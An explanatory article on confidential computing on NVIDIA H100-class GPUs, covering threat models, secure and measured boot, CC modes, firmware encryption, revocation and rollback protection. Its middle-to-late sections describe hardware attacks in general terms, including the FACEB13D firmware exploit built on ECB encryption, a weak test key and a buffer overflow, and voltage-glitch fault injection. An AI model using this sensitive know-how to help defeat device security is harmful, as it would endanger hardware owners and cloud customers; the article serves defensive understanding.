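# Confidential computing on NVIDIA H100-class GPUs: secure boot, attestation, firmware protection and fault injection

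## What a confidential GPU protects, and from whom

Confidential computing lets someone run a program on another party's machine without that party being able to read or alter the program's data, even while the program is using it. Processor makers have offered it on CPUs for about ten years. NVIDIA extended it to graphics processors (GPUs), which do most AI computation, with the H100, the first product of its Hopper generation. Early users got the feature in July 2023. It is meant to let a customer load an AI model onto a rented H100 and send it private questions without the server's owner seeing either. How well this works depends on which attacks the owner is willing to try, and NVIDIA has published lists of the attacks it intends to stop and those it does not.

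### Data in use

Data is in transit while it crosses a network, at rest while it sits in storage, and in use while a processor works on it. Encryption protects networks and disks well, but it has done much less for data in use, because an ordinary processor needs plaintext, the unencrypted form, to compute. Homomorphic encryption, a family of ciphers that allow arithmetic on encrypted values, avoids this need. But it scores low for speed in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), by the Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation industry body, and it cannot by itself show that the machine carried out the right operations.

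The gap matters most on rented hardware. A cloud provider usually divides each server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. The hypervisor, the program that creates and schedules them, can normally read all of their memory, and so can whoever controls it. Confidential computing treats the whole host (the operator of the physical machine, its operating system and its hypervisor) as possibly hostile.

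Confidential computing relies mainly on the trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates. The Confidential Computing Consortium requires that outsiders cannot view or change the data inside a TEE, or change the code that processes it. Intel's older SGX protects part of a single program, which programmers must first split into trusted and untrusted parts. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine (CVM), so existing software runs inside without changes. Each CVM has its own temporary key. An encryption engine in the CPU's memory controller uses that key to encrypt whatever the CVM writes to memory and decrypt it when the CVM reads it back, so a hypervisor that copies the memory gets only ciphertext.

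A distant customer still cannot see whether any of this is switched on. For that the hardware offers attestation, a signed statement of what it is and what it is running, and attestation rests on a few standard tools:

- A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the fingerprint.
- A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check.
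- A certificate chain is a series of signed certificates, each vouching for the next key, that leads from an authority the customer already trusts down to the key in one particular device.
- A nonce is a random number, used once, that the customer sends with a request so that a recorded answer from last month will not pass as a fresh one.

The hardware hashes its firmware (the low-level programs that run on its control processors) and signs the hashes together with the nonce. The customer then compares the hashes with the values the manufacturer published.

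### Why a confidential virtual machine is not enough

A GPU sits outside the CVM. It connects to the CPU over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard high-speed link between a processor and its add-on devices, and the host controls that link. The CPU also blocks outside devices from reading a CVM's private memory. This causes little trouble for a disk or a network card, because the CVM encrypts the data before putting it in shared memory, and the device can store or send it without decrypting it.

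That remedy fails for a GPU, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) points out in its study of the H100. A GPU computes on the data it receives, so the model and the user's input must end up as plaintext in its own memory. On the H100, that memory is 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted in the same package as the processor. With an ordinary GPU, the CVM would have to send its secrets unencrypted, where the host can read them.

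*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018), an early design for a GPU with a TEE, lists what an attacker who controls the host's software can do to a normal GPU. The attacker can change commands on their way to the GPU, including the address of the program it is about to run. They can also read the GPU's memory directly through its PCIe memory window, or map a victim's GPU memory into their own session. A confidential GPU therefore has to block the host from accessing its memory as well as encrypt its traffic, and it has to prove its identity before anyone sends it a key.

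The H100 does all of this with NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the CVM. Data passes between the CVM and the GPU through a bounce buffer, which is unprotected shared memory that holds only ciphertext. The cipher provides authenticated encryption, which adds a tag to each message so that the receiver can detect any alteration. Data sent to the GPU is stored in the compute protected region, the part of GPU memory that the host cannot access.

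Data in the GPU's HBM is in plaintext. NVIDIA's blog post introducing the feature says that the H100 does not encrypt HBM, which it considers secure against "everyday physical attack tools". Volos and colleagues reason similarly that a probe can reach the wires between a CPU and its memory modules, which run across a circuit board, while the links between a GPU and its HBM are inside a sealed package. Encrypting HBM would also reduce its bandwidth, which the GPU depends on for speed. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, instead credit the H100 with memory encryption in their comparison of designs, though they add that the details remain unclear. NVIDIA's own account is the better guide on this point.

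### NVIDIA's goals and threat lists

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), NVIDIA's first white paper on the subject, sets three goals. The first is confidentiality, meaning that the host cannot read the code and data in the virtual machine. The second is integrity, meaning that the host cannot alter them. The third is resistance to basic physical attacks, such as those using an interposer, a small circuit inserted into a connection to record or change the signals. An attacker who places an interposer on PCIe or on DDR memory (the ordinary memory modules of a server) should learn nothing from it.

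*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) repeats these goals for Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, and leaves the lists of threats unchanged. The lists only name the threats, so the table adds an example of each.

| Threat | Example | NVIDIA's position |
|---|---|---|
| Software attacks | The hypervisor tries to read GPU memory | In scope |
| Basic physical attacks | A recording device sits on the PCIe link | In scope |
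| Software rollback | The host reinstalls old firmware with a known flaw | In scope |
| Cryptographic attacks | An attacker exploits a key used twice with the same starting value | In scope |
| Data rollback and replay | The host records an encrypted message and sends it again | In scope |
| Sophisticated physical attacks | A laboratory opens the package and probes the HBM | Out of scope |
| Denial of service | The host cuts the power | Out of scope |

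This table depends heavily on the distinction between "basic" and "sophisticated" attacks, which nobody has defined precisely. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, basic attacks include extracting data from chilled memory chips, monitoring a bus, and plugging an attack device into a port. Sophisticated attacks "typically require long-term and/or invasive access", such as chip scraping and electron-microscope probes. The consortium offers this as a description rather than a formal definition, and it concedes that vendors differ over some grey areas, such as replay attacks.

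The grey area is wide in practice. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) reports on two academic attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, that defeated CPU TEEs with memory interposers costing between $50 and $1,000. Going by the consortium's examples, tapping a memory bus is a basic attack. Yet the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, notes that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from what they promise. The H100 has no DDR memory of its own, and NVIDIA relies on the CPU vendor's encryption to protect the CPU's DDR modules. Part of NVIDIA's third goal therefore depends on vendors that do not promise as much protection.

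NVIDIA's own wording varies too. The blog post that introduced the feature lists "physical attacks" as in scope, while NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of a more recent reference design, excludes them, both without qualification. The *Trust & Threat Model* also excludes side channels, which are leaks through indirect signs such as timing or power use, although the white papers describe countermeasures to some of them. A cautious customer would read those countermeasures as making such attacks harder, and would ask about each physical attack by name instead of relying on the general term.

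### The three modes

The protections are optional. Nertney defines three modes for the H100. In CC-Off, it behaves as a normal GPU, with no confidential-computing encryption or firewalls active. In CC-On, all of these protections are active and the maintenance interfaces are closed. The performance counters, which record how busy the parts of the chip are, are also disabled, because an observer could use them to infer what a program is doing. CC-DevTools is for programmers who need those counters to find out why their software is slow.

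Nertney describes CC-DevTools as full CC-On except for the data paths that the developer tools need, with encryption and bounce buffers still working, but NVIDIA's blog post calls it a partial mode "with security protections disabled". Under either description, it is unsuitable for real secrets.

The host chooses the mode by sending a command over PCIe or through the server's management controller. The change takes effect when the GPU resets, and the firmware also wipes the GPU's memory at that point. A hostile host can therefore leave the protection off, and the customer's only defence is to check the mode through attestation before sending anything of value.

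### How the design came about

Academic designs for confidential GPUs came several years before the product. Volos and colleagues proposed changing the GPU's command processor, the unit that receives work from the driver, so that it would track who owned each piece of memory and refuse access to anyone else, even if the driver was untrusted. They emulated the new features on existing NVIDIA cards, where typical machine-learning programs lost 17 to 33 percent of their speed, mostly because of encryption.

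Jang, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs*, took the opposite approach with a design called HIX, which left the GPU unmodified and changed the CPU side. They moved the important parts of the driver into an SGX enclave and locked the PCIe routing so that the operating system could not redirect traffic. Their emulated version had an average performance overhead of 26 percent. Because the GPU had no new hardware, HIX could not protect against someone tapping the PCIe link or the GPU's memory, and they ruled such attacks out of scope.

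Only a manufacturer could put changes like Graviton's into real chips, and NVIDIA did so with its own design in the H100. Both designs treat the memory in the GPU's package as trusted. The H100's design also treats the driver as trusted, which is possible because the driver now runs inside a CVM.

NVIDIA had meanwhile been hardening its firmware for other reasons. Nertney traces this work over four GPU generations. The Volta-generation V100 authenticated its firmware so that it could reject corrupted or altered code. The Turing-generation T4 also encrypted the firmware, which made it harder for attackers to search the code for weaknesses. Ampere added an external root of trust (EROT), a separate chip on the board that checks whether the GPU's firmware is still valid or NVIDIA has revoked it. At some point in the Turing and Ampere generations, NVIDIA also added countermeasures against fault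 injection, in which an attacker deliberately disturbs a chip to make it compute incorrectly. Ampere also had a trial version of confidential computing, which Microsoft offered to selected Azure customers. This version protected the confidentiality of data but not of code, and it did not guarantee the integrity of either.

Hopper put a root of trust on the GPU die, a component whose correctness the rest of the security design depends on. It also introduced measured boot, in which the chip records a hash of its firmware as it starts. Together these made attestation possible, which is the basis for calling Hopper a confidential GPU. Blackwell also supports confidential computing, as does the newer Vera Rubin platform, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

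### A rented H100 with a hostile administrator

Suppose a company has trained a valuable language model and rents one H100, attached to one CVM, to serve it to customers. A hostile host administrator may want to steal the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), read customers' prompts, or corrupt the model's answers. NVIDIA describes the same threat, saying that a model owner cannot trust the operating system, the hypervisor or the root administrator to leave the model alone.

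ANSSI distinguishes four kinds of attacker: another tenant on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access to the server, and the manufacturer or its suppliers. The person in this example is a malicious administrator who also has physical access. Confidential computing is mainly meant to stop malicious administrators, but ANSSI concludes that it is not secure enough against those who mount targeted, active attacks. ANSSI's argument concerns CPUs, but it also applies to the GPU because the CVM holds the session keys and has full control over the GPU. Gu and colleagues observe that compromising the CVM also undermines the GPU's protection.

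Some failures would be the company's own. Confidential computing does nothing about a bug in the software that serves the model, or about a program that writes customers' prompts to an unprotected log. Leaving those aside, and drawing largely on the threat model of Gu and colleagues, the administrator can try to:

- read the CVM's memory from the hypervisor, or interrupt the CVM at chosen moments to throw its software off course;
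- copy, alter or replay the traffic in the bounce buffer and on the PCIe link;
- reach into the GPU's memory and registers over PCIe, through the server's management controller, or through the debugging port that engineers use to test chips;
- leave the GPU in CC-Off or CC-DevTools and tell the company that it is in CC-On;
- present a counterfeit device, or pass off evidence from a genuine GPU elsewhere as coming from this one;
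- install different firmware on the GPU, including an old version that NVIDIA signed before anyone found its flaws;
- detach the GPU while the model is loaded and assign it to another virtual machine, in the hope that the weights are still in memory;
- fit an interposer to the server's memory or to the PCIe link or, with a laboratory and a GPU to spare, open the package;
- switch the machine off, which nothing in the design prevents, though the keys are temporary and disappear when the GPU resets.

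## How each firmware stage is checked during boot

Before an H100 can run a customer's job, several small processors have to start, and each one checks the next one's firmware before letting it run. This procedure, secure boot, is the GPU's main defence against an administrator who installs altered firmware. As Nertney and Mandakolathur define it, the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and the hardware then blocks changes to it until the next reset. Without that block, an attacker could rewrite the firmware after it passed the signature check.

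An NVIDIA engineer gave the rough order in a thread on the company's developer forum, where a user had asked how the chip's root of trust relates to SEC2:

1. the external root of trust (EROT), on boards that have one;
2. the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), which is on the GPU chip itself;
3. the GPU System Processor (GSP), a control processor that runs NVIDIA's resource manager, the firmware that initialises the GPU and allocates its parts to programs;
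4. SEC2, a security processor that verifies and decrypts commands and data sent to the GPU.

NVIDIA has not published a detailed specification of the boot sequence. Outsiders know it mostly from open-source driver code, which shows what the driver sends to the GPU and what the GPU returns, but not what the GPU does in between.

### The EROT and the FSP

The EROT on H100 boards is a Microchip CEC1736 controller. Dell's *PowerEdge* support page supports this identification, since the H100 EROT firmware file it discusses has the chip's number in its name. The EROT controls the flash memory that stores the GPU's firmware and any updates to it. At power-on, it reads the FSP's firmware from the flash, checks that it is authentic and loads it. The FSP then checks the firmware again using its boot ROM, which nobody can rewrite after manufacture.

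When a forum user asked why NVIDIA needed the EROT, the engineer replied that the chip in charge of updating the flash might as well check its contents. The EROT can also attest to itself and to the flash through a separate management channel. The engineer considers it the more fundamental root of trust because it starts first, but the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the FSP as the GPU's internal root of trust. For a customer worried about physical access, the FSP's check is probably more important. Someone could replace a separate chip on the board, but the boot ROM is inside the GPU. On a board without an EROT, the boot ROM also provides the only check.

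To check that the FSP has started properly, NVIDIA's code for Nova (2026), a new open-source Linux driver, reads a status register every 10 milliseconds and stops with an error if the register does not show a successful FSP boot within five seconds. It is less clear what the EROT does with a bad image. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* list for servers with its Grace CPU describes an EROT that falls back to another boot chain when one is corrupt, but that concerns the CPU's firmware. The forum thread does not cover failures on the H100.

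### The Chain of Trust message

Once the FSP is running, it needs the driver to supply two firmware images for the GSP: GSP-FMC, the first replaceable code that the GSP runs, and GSP-RM, the resource manager. Both usually come with the driver, so NVIDIA can update them without rewriting the flash.

Gu and colleagues followed this launch by monitoring the driver on an H100. The driver unpacks both images into unprotected system memory and calculates how much GPU memory the firmware will need. It then sends the FSP a Chain of Trust message. According to the Linux kernel documentation and the Nova code, the message contains:

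- the address of the GSP-FMC image in system memory;
- a SHA-384 hash, which is a 48-byte fingerprint;
- a public key and a signature for RSA-3K, a signature scheme with keys about 3,000 bits long;
- the position and size of a region of GPU memory reserved for firmware services;
- the address of the boot arguments, a block of data that includes the location of the description of GSP-RM;
- a version number, which is 1 for Hopper and 2 for Blackwell, according to a driver patch that Courbot (2026) posted.

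The message thus tells the FSP where to find the image but does not include it. The FSP copies the image, verifies its signature and, if the signature is valid, starts GSP-FMC. Gu and colleagues list the copying before the verification. This order matters for security because the original sits in memory that the host can write to. If the FSP verified the original and then copied it, a hostile host could swap the image between the two steps. Once the FSP has its own copy, changes to the original have no effect.

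If the check fails, the FSP returns an error code and the driver stops. For example, an H100 owner's log in the forum thread *VBIOS update on H100 (Intel TDX + H100)* contains the error "FSP boot cmds failed. RM cannot boot." The message does not give the cause, and the owner asked whether outdated firmware on the card was to blame. The GPU is unusable after such a failure, but this gives a hostile host no new power, since it can already switch the machine off.

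### The public key in the message

According to the Linux kernel documentation, the FSP verifies the signature "against the provided public key and hash". Taken literally, this would provide no protection, because an attacker could sign their own firmware with a new private key and put the matching public key in the message. The signature would be valid, but it would prove only that whoever supplied the key had also signed the firmware.

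The host can load its own driver before it hands over the GPU, and the message does not identify the driver that sent it. The FSP therefore has to treat every key it receives as possibly the attacker's, even if the customer trusts the driver inside the CVM.

The manufacturer usually stores a hash of the genuine public key in the chip, either in read-only memory or in fuses, which are tiny links that the factory burns once to record a value. The chip hashes the key it receives and uses that key to check the signature only if the result matches the stored hash. The key can therefore come from an untrusted sender, because a substitute would have a different hash and the chip would reject it. Storing the hash also takes much less space than storing the key, which would explain why the key travels with the firmware.

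The H100 almost certainly does something like this, but the public descriptions do not confirm it. The kernel documentation does not mention a stored reference. The Nova code copies the key into the message along with the signature, but this does not show what the FSP compares the key with. Nertney and Mandakolathur come closest to confirming it, writing that the on-die root of trust verifies "the key fused onto the GPU" as well as the firmware. But that key seems to be the one that identifies an individual GPU, whereas checking NVIDIA's signature on firmware requires NVIDIA's public key.

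The case for a stored reference therefore depends on NVIDIA's statement that the GPU runs only NVIDIA-signed firmware, which could not be true if the FSP accepted every key. The statement does not establish where the reference is, how many keys the chip accepts, or whether NVIDIA can revoke a key.

### From GSP-FMC to GSP-RM

GSP-FMC loads the resource manager, GSP-RM. It reads the size information that the driver prepared, allocates GPU memory, copies GSP-RM into it and verifies the copy. It then points the processor at GSP-RM's first instruction. From then on, GSP-RM manages the GPU and takes requests from the driver.

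Gu and colleagues do not specify which key GSP-FMC uses for this check. GSP-FMC could safely carry the key in its own image, because the FSP has already verified that image. They also mention a boot ROM in the GSP, which runs before the GPU loads and authenticates GSP-FMC, so it is hard to tell from outside how the GSP's boot ROM and the FSP divide the work.

A failure at this stage leaves a different trace. In the forum thread *Second RTX PRO 6000 GPU fails to initialize*, the owner of a Blackwell workstation card posted a log showing error 0xb from GSP-FMC as it tried to boot the GSP. The driver then could not initialise the card, and the owner could not tell whether the cause was corrupt firmware or broken hardware. Such an error is not evidence for or against tampering.

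The sources define "FMC" differently. The Linux kernel documentation expands it as "Falcon Microcontroller", after an older family of NVIDIA control processors, while Gu and colleagues expand it as "First Mutable Code". The second reading makes more sense because GSP-FMC is firmware, not a processor, and the GSP that runs it uses the newer RISC-V design.

### Refusing code and recording it

Secure boot decides whether a piece of firmware may run. Measured boot only records what ran, as hashes called measurements, which the H100 keeps in special registers. The forum thread describes them as registers that firmware can "extend". In the usual scheme, extending a register means replacing its value as follows:

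new value = hash(old value followed by new measurement)

Firmware cannot set such a register to a value of its choice. The register's value depends on every earlier measurement and their order, so code that runs late in the boot cannot erase the record of what ran before it.

A customer needs both secure boot and measured boot. Secure boot accepts any firmware that NVIDIA has signed and not revoked, which may include a version with a recently discovered flaw. It also accepts a GPU in CC-Off, since that is a normal operating mode. Neither case involves forged code, so only the measurements can reveal them. Measured boot alone is not enough either, because hostile firmware that started early enough could write false measurements to the registers.

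Besides firmware, the H100's measurements cover the fuses that control debugging access, the state of the PCIe firewall, and whether the GPU is in production or development mode, according to *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a conference talk by NVIDIA and Microsoft. Some of these values stay fixed for the whole session, while others can change after boot.

### Switching confidential computing on

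The same talk sets out how a GPU enters CC mode:

1. The host or the server's management controller writes the new mode to an EEPROM, a small chip that keeps its contents without power.
2. The host resets the GPU.
3. The GPU's firmware erases the GPU's memory and internal state, including all session keys.
4. The firmware sets up the firewalls and only then enables PCIe.
5. The driver in the CVM opens a protected session with the GPU.
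6. The CVM collects the attestation report, and the customer's software or a remote service checks it.
7. If the check succeeds, the GPU may run the customer's programs.

The Chain of Trust message has to come between steps 4 and 5, because the driver needs PCIe to send it and the GSP has to be running before it can take part in the session.

A change to confidential computing (CC) mode takes effect only after a reset because the GPU keeps two values for each setting. The Linux kernel documentation calls these settings "knobs" and lists CC mode among them. The active value applies to the current boot, and the persistent value takes over at the next one. A host therefore cannot turn off the protection while a customer's model is in GPU memory, since the required reset would erase the model.

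The erasure, which NVIDIA calls a scrub, happens at every reset, whatever the old and new modes are. The GPU blocks all of its PCIe memory windows until the scrub finishes, so a hostile administrator who moves the GPU to another virtual machine finds no weights on it. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the GPU locks itself when the CVM and its driver exit and stays locked until the next reset. The GPU accepts only one driver load per boot in CC mode, so the administrator cannot simply start a new driver.

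The sources differ slightly on when the scrub happens. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud say it happens at the next boot, whereas Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a clean-up of the GPU's state before the CVM shuts down. If the scrub happens only at the next boot, the weights may stay in the GPU's memory for some time after the customer has left, protected only by the lock and the firewalls. A customer who wants more certainty could overwrite the weights before giving up the machine.

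### Ampere's longer chain

Ampere GPUs also checked signatures at boot, but the driver had much more to do. A boot ROM in SEC2 verified a program called Booter, which ran on SEC2 and loaded GSP-RM onto the GSP. The driver also had to extract a program called FWSEC from the VBIOS (the firmware stored on the card) and run it. FWSEC verifies firmware after a reset and loads it onto other GPU processors, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*. In a mailing-list exchange with Courbot, the developer Zhi Wang placed FWSEC after SEC2's boot ROM and before Booter.

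Hopper replaced this procedure with one in which the FSP starts by itself and the driver sends a single message. This probably makes boot easier to secure, because an untrusted driver has fewer steps to skip, repeat or reorder. The difference does not mean that Ampere would run unsigned code.

### Blackwell and the role of SEC2

According to the Linux kernel documentation, Blackwell keeps the FSP procedure, and the GSP starts with "no SEC2 involvement" on both Hopper and Blackwell. Comments in the Nova code match this. But Gu and colleagues found in NVIDIA's kernel driver that, from Blackwell onwards, SEC2 can also start the GSP by a method much like the FSP's.

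A user's forum post, *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize*, suggests that at least one Blackwell product does this. The log from the DGX Spark, a desktop machine with a Blackwell chip, records that the "SEC2 secure boot partition timed out" while the driver was preparing SEC2's boot commands. Different Blackwell chips may therefore use different routes, and the log does not show which one the data-centre models take.

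The accounts of Hopper conflict as well. For the talk and the patents, the table follows the reading of Gu and colleagues.

| Source | SEC2's place in Hopper's boot | Sets up CC mode | Handles attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel documentation | None | Not covered | Not covered |
| NVIDIA forum thread | Last, after the GSP | Not covered | GSP signs the messages |
| Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud | Not covered | FSP | FSP |
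| NVIDIA's patents | Not covered | SEC2 | SEC2 |

The accounts of boot order may not conflict. The kernel documentation only explains how to get the GSP running. The forum engineer was answering a question about confidential computing, which also needs SEC2, so the GSP may start SEC2 after the steps the documentation covers. Linux's open-source drivers also provide weak evidence about CC mode. Nouveau, an older open-source driver, does not support confidential computing, according to Skeggs (2025), who added its Hopper support. In the Nova patch that Courtney (2026) reviewed, the driver leaves the boot-argument fields for setting up the protected session at zero.

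The conflict over CC setup and attestation is harder to resolve. The talk's diagrams show SEC2 in an Ampere GPU and the FSP in Hopper, which suggests that NVIDIA moved some security work from SEC2 to the FSP. The patents may partly describe the older arrangement, as NVIDIA filed the earliest in 2021. They also use deliberately broad language, so they are a poor guide to what any particular chip does. The forum engineer gives a more specific answer, in which one partition of the GSP's firmware handles the protected session's messages and another signs them for attestation.

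Gu and colleagues argue that the choice between the FSP and SEC2 makes no difference to security, because both are inside the trusted boundary. That is true for an attacker who cannot get into either processor, but the choice matters more once somebody finds a flaw in one processor's firmware. For example, public accounts conflict on whether a flaw in SEC2's firmware would expose only the data passing through SEC2 or also the key that signs attestation reports.

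## Firmware encryption, signing and revocation

A valid firmware signature proves that NVIDIA produced the firmware and that nobody has changed it since. The firmware may still contain a bug that an attacker can exploit, and its signature stays valid after someone discovers the bug. NVIDIA therefore also encrypts firmware so that outsiders cannot easily search it for bugs, and revokes old versions so that attackers cannot go back to them after NVIDIA fixes a bug.

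| Protection | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | Running altered firmware | An attacker exploits a flaw in genuine firmware |
| Encryption | Reading the firmware | An attacker obtains the key, the source code or another readable copy |
| Revocation and rollback protection | Running an old version with a known flaw | An attacker exploits a flaw that NVIDIA has not yet fixed |

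### Secrecy and independent review

Anyone can download NVIDIA's driver and extract the firmware files inside it. If a file is not encrypted, a disassembler can turn its machine code into readable instructions. According to Nertney, NVIDIA began encrypting firmware with the T4 to prevent this. Without a readable copy, an attacker has to send inputs to a working GPU and guess at the code from its responses, which takes much longer.

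Encryption hinders well-meaning researchers in the same way. Gu and colleagues had to infer what each processor in the H100 does from the driver's messages and NVIDIA's patents. They argue that this lack of transparency makes it hard to judge whether the product meets the security requirements of confidential computing. NVIDIA also keeps the source code of most of these components private. Researchers can study closed software from its machine code, but not when that code is encrypted.

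Customers are in a similar position. They can use attestation to check which firmware is running, but they have to rely on NVIDIA's description of what that firmware does.

Secrecy can also end suddenly. AleksandarK reported in *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code* that a group called LAPSUS$ broke into NVIDIA in 2022 and stole about a terabyte of data, including source code for GPU drivers and firmware. A leak like this helps attackers more than reviewers, because reputable researchers usually cannot work from stolen material. Encryption is therefore best seen as a way to slow attackers down, and the firmware should be safe even if they can read it.

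### Which Hopper firmware is encrypted

NVIDIA signs all of the H100's firmware but has not said whether it encrypts all of it. The H100 probably has some encrypted firmware, since it builds on generations that did, but NVIDIA has not published a list of which images it encrypts. For the FSP's firmware, GSP-FMC, GSP-RM and SEC2's firmware, the public record establishes only that NVIDIA signs them.

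Gu and colleagues describe the GPU copying and verifying each of the two GSP images during launch, but they don't mention decryption. This might mean that NVIDIA signs these images but doesn't encrypt them. However, the researchers could not observe what happens inside the GPU, so they would have missed a decryption step there.

More is known about Ampere because a group of hobbyists broke the encryption on some of its firmware. They succeeded partly because of how NVIDIA had applied the cipher.

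### How encryption can reveal repetition

AES, the standard cipher for this purpose, encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes. A mode of operation is a rule for applying it to files longer than one block. Electronic Codebook (ECB) mode encrypts every block separately with the same key, so identical plaintext blocks produce identical ciphertext blocks. Cipher Block Chaining (CBC) mode combines each plaintext block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it, and uses a starting value for the first block.

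A toy cipher shows the difference. Suppose each block is a single digit, and the cipher encrypts it by multiplying by 3, adding 4 and keeping only the last digit. For example, 7 gives 25, so it encrypts to 5. The toy version of CBC adds the previous ciphertext digit to each plaintext digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum before encrypting it. The first plaintext digit has no previous ciphertext digit, so CBC adds a starting value of 6 instead. The file contains two digits of content, padded to a fixed length with three zeros.

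| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ECB ciphertext | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| CBC ciphertext | 3 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 5 |

With ECB, the three 4s show that the file ends with a repeated value. An observer who knows that programmers often pad files with zeros can guess that 4 stands for 0. With CBC, the same three zeros become 1, 7 and 5.

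One matching pair of plaintext and ciphertext does not reveal an AES key unless the key is predictable. An observer who knows that the plaintext is all zeros can test a guessed key by encrypting zeros with it and comparing the result with the ciphertext, but even the shortest AES keys have 2^128 possible values, far too many to try.

A predictable key would also have been vulnerable under CBC. When a file ends in blocks of zeros, the cipher's input for each of those blocks is the previous ciphertext block, so an observer who suspects the padding can test key guesses. A weak key is a more serious mistake than using ECB, although ECB makes the padding easier to spot.

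NVIDIA is aware that repeated ciphertext is a problem. Nertney's white paper calls it "unacceptable" in traffic between the CPU and GPU, where the H100 uses a different encryption mode that avoids it.

### The FACEB13D exploit

NVIDIA sold the CMP 170HX card for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The card uses the same Ampere chip as the A100, NVIDIA's data-centre GPU of that generation, but NVIDIA restricted its computing speed and limited its usable memory to 8 or 10 gigabytes. After Ethereum stopped using miners, owners began looking for ways to run AI models on the cards.

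Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM*, from August 2026, covers a software tool that raises the 8-gigabyte NVIDIA mining card to 64 gigabytes and the 10-gigabyte card to 40. niconiconi's earlier teardown, *All GB/s without FLOPS*, was too pessimistic in judging that modifying the VBIOS was unlikely to remove the restrictions because NVIDIA signs it.

The following month, at a hacker conference in Darmstadt, Krohn (2026) explained in the talk *FACEB13D exploit* how a group had unlocked the card's full computing speed and 64 gigabytes of memory. The group first installed various CMP 170HX VBIOS versions on an engineering sample of the A100. From the results, they concluded that the restrictions came from the firmware and not from fuses or defects in the chip. Some restrictions may still come from fuses, since Kate (2026) later used fault injection to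 change the same chip's fuses and unlock more of its features, as described in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*.

Krohn's group then compared firmware files and noticed that NVIDIA ships each program in a production version and a test version, and encrypts and signs each version with its own keys. In the VBIOS, NVIDIA had encrypted the microcode (small programs for the GPU's control processors) with AES in ECB mode. The zeros at the end of each test program appeared as a recurring pattern, which gave the group a matching pair of plaintext and ciphertext. The test key was predictable, so they could guess it and confirm the guess.

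With the key, they could read the test version of Booter, the program that loads the resource manager on Ampere, and they found an overflow in it. An overflow happens when a program copies more data into an area of memory than fits there. The excess overwrites neighbouring values, which may include the address of the next instruction to run. An attacker who controls the excess can make the program run pieces of its own code in an order its programmers never intended.

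The GPU verifies Booter before running it, and Booter passes because it is genuine. The attacker takes control afterwards, using instructions that NVIDIA wrote and signed, so this attack does not require a forged signature.

Encrypting the production version did little to protect it, because NVIDIA also distributed a test version under a weak key. NVIDIA presumably builds both versions from nearly the same source code, so a flaw in one is likely to be in the other. The group could study the test version and use what they learned on a retail card.

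NVIDIA may have had some protection against overflows. Kate credits earlier work by Jon Pry, whose *A Canary in the Crypto Mine* is about defeating stack protection in a GPU's security coprocessor. Stack protection places a check value next to the data that an overflow would overwrite, so the program can detect the overflow and stop.

The vulnerable program, Booter, runs on a Falcon, one of NVIDIA's older control processors. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, Falcon programs run at one of three security levels. Programs at the highest level, Heavy Secure, can access almost everything on the chip, and the hardware checks their signatures. Booter probably runs at this level, since it has to load other trusted firmware. That would explain why a single overflow was enough to lift the card's restrictions.

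### What the exploit means for the H100

FACEB13D alone does not break an H100. Hopper starts the GSP through the FSP instead of Booter. Gu and colleagues describe the FSP, GSP and SEC2 on Hopper as RISC-V processors, which use a different instruction set from Falcon. NVIDIA has also hardened its newer cores against some kinds of attack, and there is no public evidence that Hopper's firmware uses ECB or the same test key.

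The exploit also had a different purpose. Krohn's group wanted to unlock hardware they owned and did not try to read another user's data or forge an attestation report. Still, they had much the same access as the hostile administrator in the H100's threat model.

A similar overflow in Hopper's firmware would be serious because attestation might not reveal it. The GPU measures each firmware image at load time. If an attacker exploits a genuine image after that, the recorded hash still matches the one NVIDIA published, and the customer sees a normal report. The customer would be safe only if NVIDIA knew about the flaw, fixed it and stopped the old version from passing attestation.

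### Rollback protection

Even after a firmware flaw is fixed, a hostile host could reinstall the vulnerable version. NVIDIA lists this attack, called software rollback, as an in-scope threat.

Chip makers usually prevent rollback with a minimum version number stored in fuses. Each firmware image has a version number. The signature covers this number, so nobody can change it. At boot, the chip rejects any image with a number below the minimum. After a security fix, the manufacturer's update burns more fuses to raise the minimum, which nobody can normally lower. NVIDIA has not published the details of its method for Hopper.

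HGX Hopper is NVIDIA's server board for up to eight H100-class GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, when operators use confidential computing with HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later, rollback to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". This could mean that the hardware refuses the older firmware, or only that NVIDIA will not help if something goes wrong. In the second case, a hostile host might still be able to install the older firmware.

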